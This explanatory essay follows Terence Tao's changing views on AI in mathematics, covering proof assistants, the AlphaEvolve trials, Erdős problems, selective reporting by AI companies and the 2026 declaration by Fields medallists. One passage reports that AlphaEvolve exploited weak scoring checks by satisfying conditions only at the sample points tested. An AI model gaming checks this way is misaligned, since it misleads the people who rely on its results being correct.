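When Tao wrote the July posts, he was using AI tools himself and encouraging other mathematicians to try them. In 2023 he had predicted that AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics by 2026 if people used it correctly. After testing an OpenAI model in September 2024, he said working with it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he thought current models were "ready for primetime", according to Nicholson's *Terence Tao* (2026), an article on OpenAI's own forum.

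The Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Tao uses AI to search the literature, debug code, draw plots and try what he calls "crazier things", ideas that would once have taken days to explore. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Terence Tao*) that his current papers would take five times as long to write without AI. But he added that without it he would never have included so much code and so many pictures, and that he still did the hardest part of the mathematics with pen and paper.

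### Letting AI propose and software check

Tao prefers to pair an unreliable source of ideas with a strict check. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, describes how proof assistants such as Lean let people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together. The software checks every piece, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. A tool that usually fails can still be useful, because a wrong answer wastes only the time and money needed to produce and reject it. This helps explain how Tao could be keen on the tools but wary of the scores, because Lean cannot check a company's account of how many attempts a proof took.

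In November 2025, four months after the Olympiad posts, Tao and three co-authors published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), a large trial of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system. They gave it 67 problems, some solved and some open. Most asked for an object that scores as well as possible on some measure, such as a dense packing of shapes. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, a fixed piece of code runs and scores them, and the model then modifies some of the best. In most of the experiments, the programs searched for the object instead of building it directly. One compute-intensive call to the model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates that needed little compute.

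AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, improved on it in several and fell short in others. One of them was the Olympiad's problem 6, which neither company's model had solved. The task is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement. A contestant would also have to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, which AlphaEvolve is not designed to do.

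The finite Kakeya problem shows the whole process, from finding a construction to checking its proof. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. The points form a grid on which arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, so three-dimensional space has p³ points. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points. When p is 13, the set has 697 of the 2,197 points and contains a line in each of the 183 directions. A second system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

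The improvement was small, since the best earlier set had the same first two terms. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check them by hand.

The trial also measured the effect of a hint, one of the altered conditions on Tao's July list. The task was to build Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. For every point of the plane, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through it. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without saying how to build one. Its results immediately improved a lot, and it eventually found sets that left out about that many points. When q is 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of omitted points from about 94,000 to about a million.

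AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt. It also exploited weak checks. For example, if the scoring code tested a condition only at sample points, a program could satisfy the condition there and violate it elsewhere. Tao's way of working is therefore only as reliable as the check, which for many problems someone has to design carefully.

Georgiev and colleagues followed the reporting rules that Tao wanted from AI companies. They set out to share results on every problem they tried, including brief attempts, and averaged some measurements over up to 100 runs. They also reported costs. On one fairly simple problem, they spent a few dollars on many runs of a cheap model and beat the published record, but the same model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets.

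### The Erdős problems

Tao has also followed AI's progress on a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He told Patel in March 2026 that people had solved about 50 of them with AI help and that about 600 remained open. Nearly all of the 50 had attracted almost no published work. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with a result already in the literature.

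According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the site changed 111 problems from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, although some of those changes recorded older proofs. At that rate, fifty solutions would take about nine months. The fifty solutions were a real contribution, but less dramatic than a series of separate announcements made them look.

Tao repeated his July argument to Patel and added a rough figure. In systematic studies, he said, an AI tool solves any given problem perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the time, but "they can buy scale, and you just pick the winners". At that rate, one pass through 600 open problems would give a company about 6 to 12 solutions to publicise, while a mathematician who tried the same tool on one problem would nearly always be disappointed. Tao wanted standard sets of problems so that people would not have to rely on companies' own reports.

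The percentage describes the models of early 2026, and it doesn't stay constant over repeated passes through the problems. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem on the site, and none had produced a further solution without human help, because the easy problems had already been solved.

Patel drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts. He said that once a model reaches a given level of ability, its owner can run copies of it on every problem at that level, which nobody can do with a human expert. Tao agreed that this breadth was new and valuable. He thought mathematicians should redesign their work around it, with AI mapping whole classes of problems and people working on the hard ones that remained.

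### Dimensions of intelligence and "general cleverness"

Tao extended his July argument in two posts from late 2025. In November, he commented on a popular two-dimensional picture of human and AI abilities. He preferred it to a single scale from subhuman to superhuman, but still thought it far too simple, because cognitive tasks vary along an enormous number of dimensions. He wrote that AI tools already outperform experts along many of these dimensions, but that such dimensions are sparse among the whole set. Human ability is also uneven, so people and tools with different strengths can achieve much more together than any of them could alone.

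In July, Tao warned against comparing scores earned under different conditions. If the November post is right, even scores earned under identical conditions would not establish a general ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's uneven Olympiad marks also suggest this.

The argument has a gap, however, because tasks can vary in thousands of ways while the abilities they require still rise together. A single number would then predict a good deal about performance. Leading models improved at both olympiad and research problems over the same period, which suggests a strong link, at least within mathematics.

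In December, Tao doubted that current tools could reach artificial general intelligence and proposed calling what they were achieving "general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by partly improvised means. These means might be random, rely on brute force, or repeat tricks from the training data, but with strict checking they could still succeed on more and more tasks. He compared the result to a magic trick that loses some of its wonder once people know how it works.

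In people, cleverness and intelligence tend to go together, so a gold medal is evidence that a student can also learn a new subject or develop an idea over months. Tao thinks the two are much less closely linked in AI. Even a model that earned gold under exactly the students' conditions might therefore lack the other abilities that people expect of a gold medallist.

He told Patel he thought AI tools lacked the process in which two mathematicians try an idea together, see why it fails, adjust it and gradually map out what works. He compared the tools to machines that can jump higher than any person but can't hold on to a ledge halfway up and pull others after them. Models also didn't retain what they had done when a new session began, he said.

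The boundary between cleverness and intelligence is hard to draw in practice. Patel pointed out that the astronomer Johannes Kepler spent about twenty years trying relationships between the planets' orbits, some of them absurd, before he found his third law. Tao accepted that Kepler had to go through many ideas, but replied that good data for testing them mattered just as much. Trying many ideas and testing them against data is close to what Tao himself describes as cleverness combined with strict checking. His definition also depends on how a solver reaches an answer, so solved problems alone cannot show that a system has moved from cleverness to intelligence. The distinction is useful for interpreting a result, but not for predicting which problems AI will solve next.

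### What AI achieved in 2026, and whether Tao was too slow

AI was solving major open problems in many fields of mathematics by late 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* dates significant autonomous contributions to July or earlier, and cites the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane. On 8 September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, explains that OpenAI's internal model had shown that a flow subject to an outside force can break down in finite time. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, identifies this as a solution to the Millennium Prize variant of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372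 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

Tao was often too cautious, judging by these events. Before the 2025 Olympiad, he thought the methods of the time were insufficient for a gold medal. In March 2026 he told Patel that the burst of purely AI solutions to Erdős problems seemed to be a one-off. He also expected people working with AI to dominate mathematics for "a lot longer", and doubted that fully autonomous attempts were the right approach to the most famous problems, six months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

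Tao did allow for surprises, telling Patel that the next big advance in the models might solve a few more Erdős problems and that an AI might solve a prestigious one by luck. His 2023 forecast that AI would become a useful co-author held up well. Other leading mathematicians' assessments of AI also went out of date. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription, and by August 2026 reported that it surpassed him on some tasks. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) recalls that in early May 2026 it still seemed necessary to prepare slides persuading mathematicians that language models could sometimes help with research.

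The criticism of Tao's forecasts is fair. A student who planned a career around the March interview would have been badly surprised by September. The criticism applies much less to his rules for interpreting a result, because nobody can infer from rapid progress how many attempts a particular success took. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports a bolder forecast by Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields medallists, who predicted at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years.

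### What solved problems are for

Tao lectured at the same congress and set aside the question of capability. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), first turns the debate into a template: some AI tools will do some research tasks with some success rate, at some expense and with some human supervision. Anyone making a claim about AI has to specify each "some". These details overlap with much of the July list, and Tao also repeated his complaint about selective reporting.

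He then asked readers to assume that a fairly strong version of the claim was true, whether or not they believed it, and to consider what mathematicians want from their subject. He listed solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training students and sustaining a community. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. A hard problem might lead to a new technique, then to a group of researchers who used it, and then to textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of solved problems as a proxy for progress on the other goals.

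The link weakens when someone pursues the proxy for its own sake. Tao described five stages through which a solution should pass:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. People or software verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the subject's standard theory, often with a better proof.

AI greatly speeds up the first two stages. The fourth depends on people, and Tao thought the fifth was the one AI could optimise least. Proofs therefore pile up between the early stages and the later ones. The Erdős site already had dozens of AI-generated submissions, many probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert volunteer to check them. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves.

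Tao proposed giving less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He also suggested that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if software has verified the proof. That requirement makes sense for a journal that wants its readers to learn something. It makes less sense for an engineer who only needs to know that a statement is true and would gain nothing from waiting for someone to understand the proof.

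Tao does not seem to have moved the goalposts between 2025, when he asked whether AI had really matched people, and 2026, when he asked whether solving problems mattered. Before AI's biggest results, he had already discussed how the different goals of mathematics support one another in a 2007 essay, and had told Patel in March 2026 that a problem is "kind of a proxy for measuring progress".

The argument became a public protest on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields medallists had drawn up within about a week. They accepted that AI could solve major outstanding problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as benchmarks, because hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. They also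 wrote that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study.

In October Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech that he had planned more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof" but changed a great deal because of recent events (Tao, 2026, *Math 2.0*). In his slides, he says that anyone with enough computation and access to the leading models can now solve many open problems once thought difficult, often quickly and increasingly without special expertise. He attributes this to three features of mathematics: people or software can check a proof objectively, the work needs no physical experiments, and models can train on a large, high-quality literature.

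According to the slides, most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. This usefully corrects the impression that mathematics is nearly finished, but it is a weak measure of AI's limits because mathematicians can always pose harder problems. The share of attempted problems that AI solved would be a better measure, but it can't be worked out from OpenAI's total of 372.

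### What changed in Tao's view

From the July posts to the October slides, Tao kept asking what resources produced a result and what the result stands for. The result in question was a medal in 2025, which people took as a sign of general mathematical ability, and a solved problem in 2026, which mathematicians had long taken as a sign of understanding.

Tao came to think much more highly of the tools. He first saw them as occasionally succeeding on neglected problems, and later as solving many difficult ones on request. His main worry also changed. Full disclosure of methods, failures and costs would have addressed most of his July complaint, but his September complaint would still apply even if every AI proof were correct and every company reported all its attempts.

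"Cautiously optimistic" still fits his view of what mathematics could become. At Harvard in November 2026 he called its future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, and imagined testing one method on a thousand problems at once, as medical researchers test a drug on a thousand patients. He uses AI for most of his coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself. The phrase is too mild for his view of the AI industry's present course, since in the October slides he calls the blind pursuit of solved problems "actively harmful".
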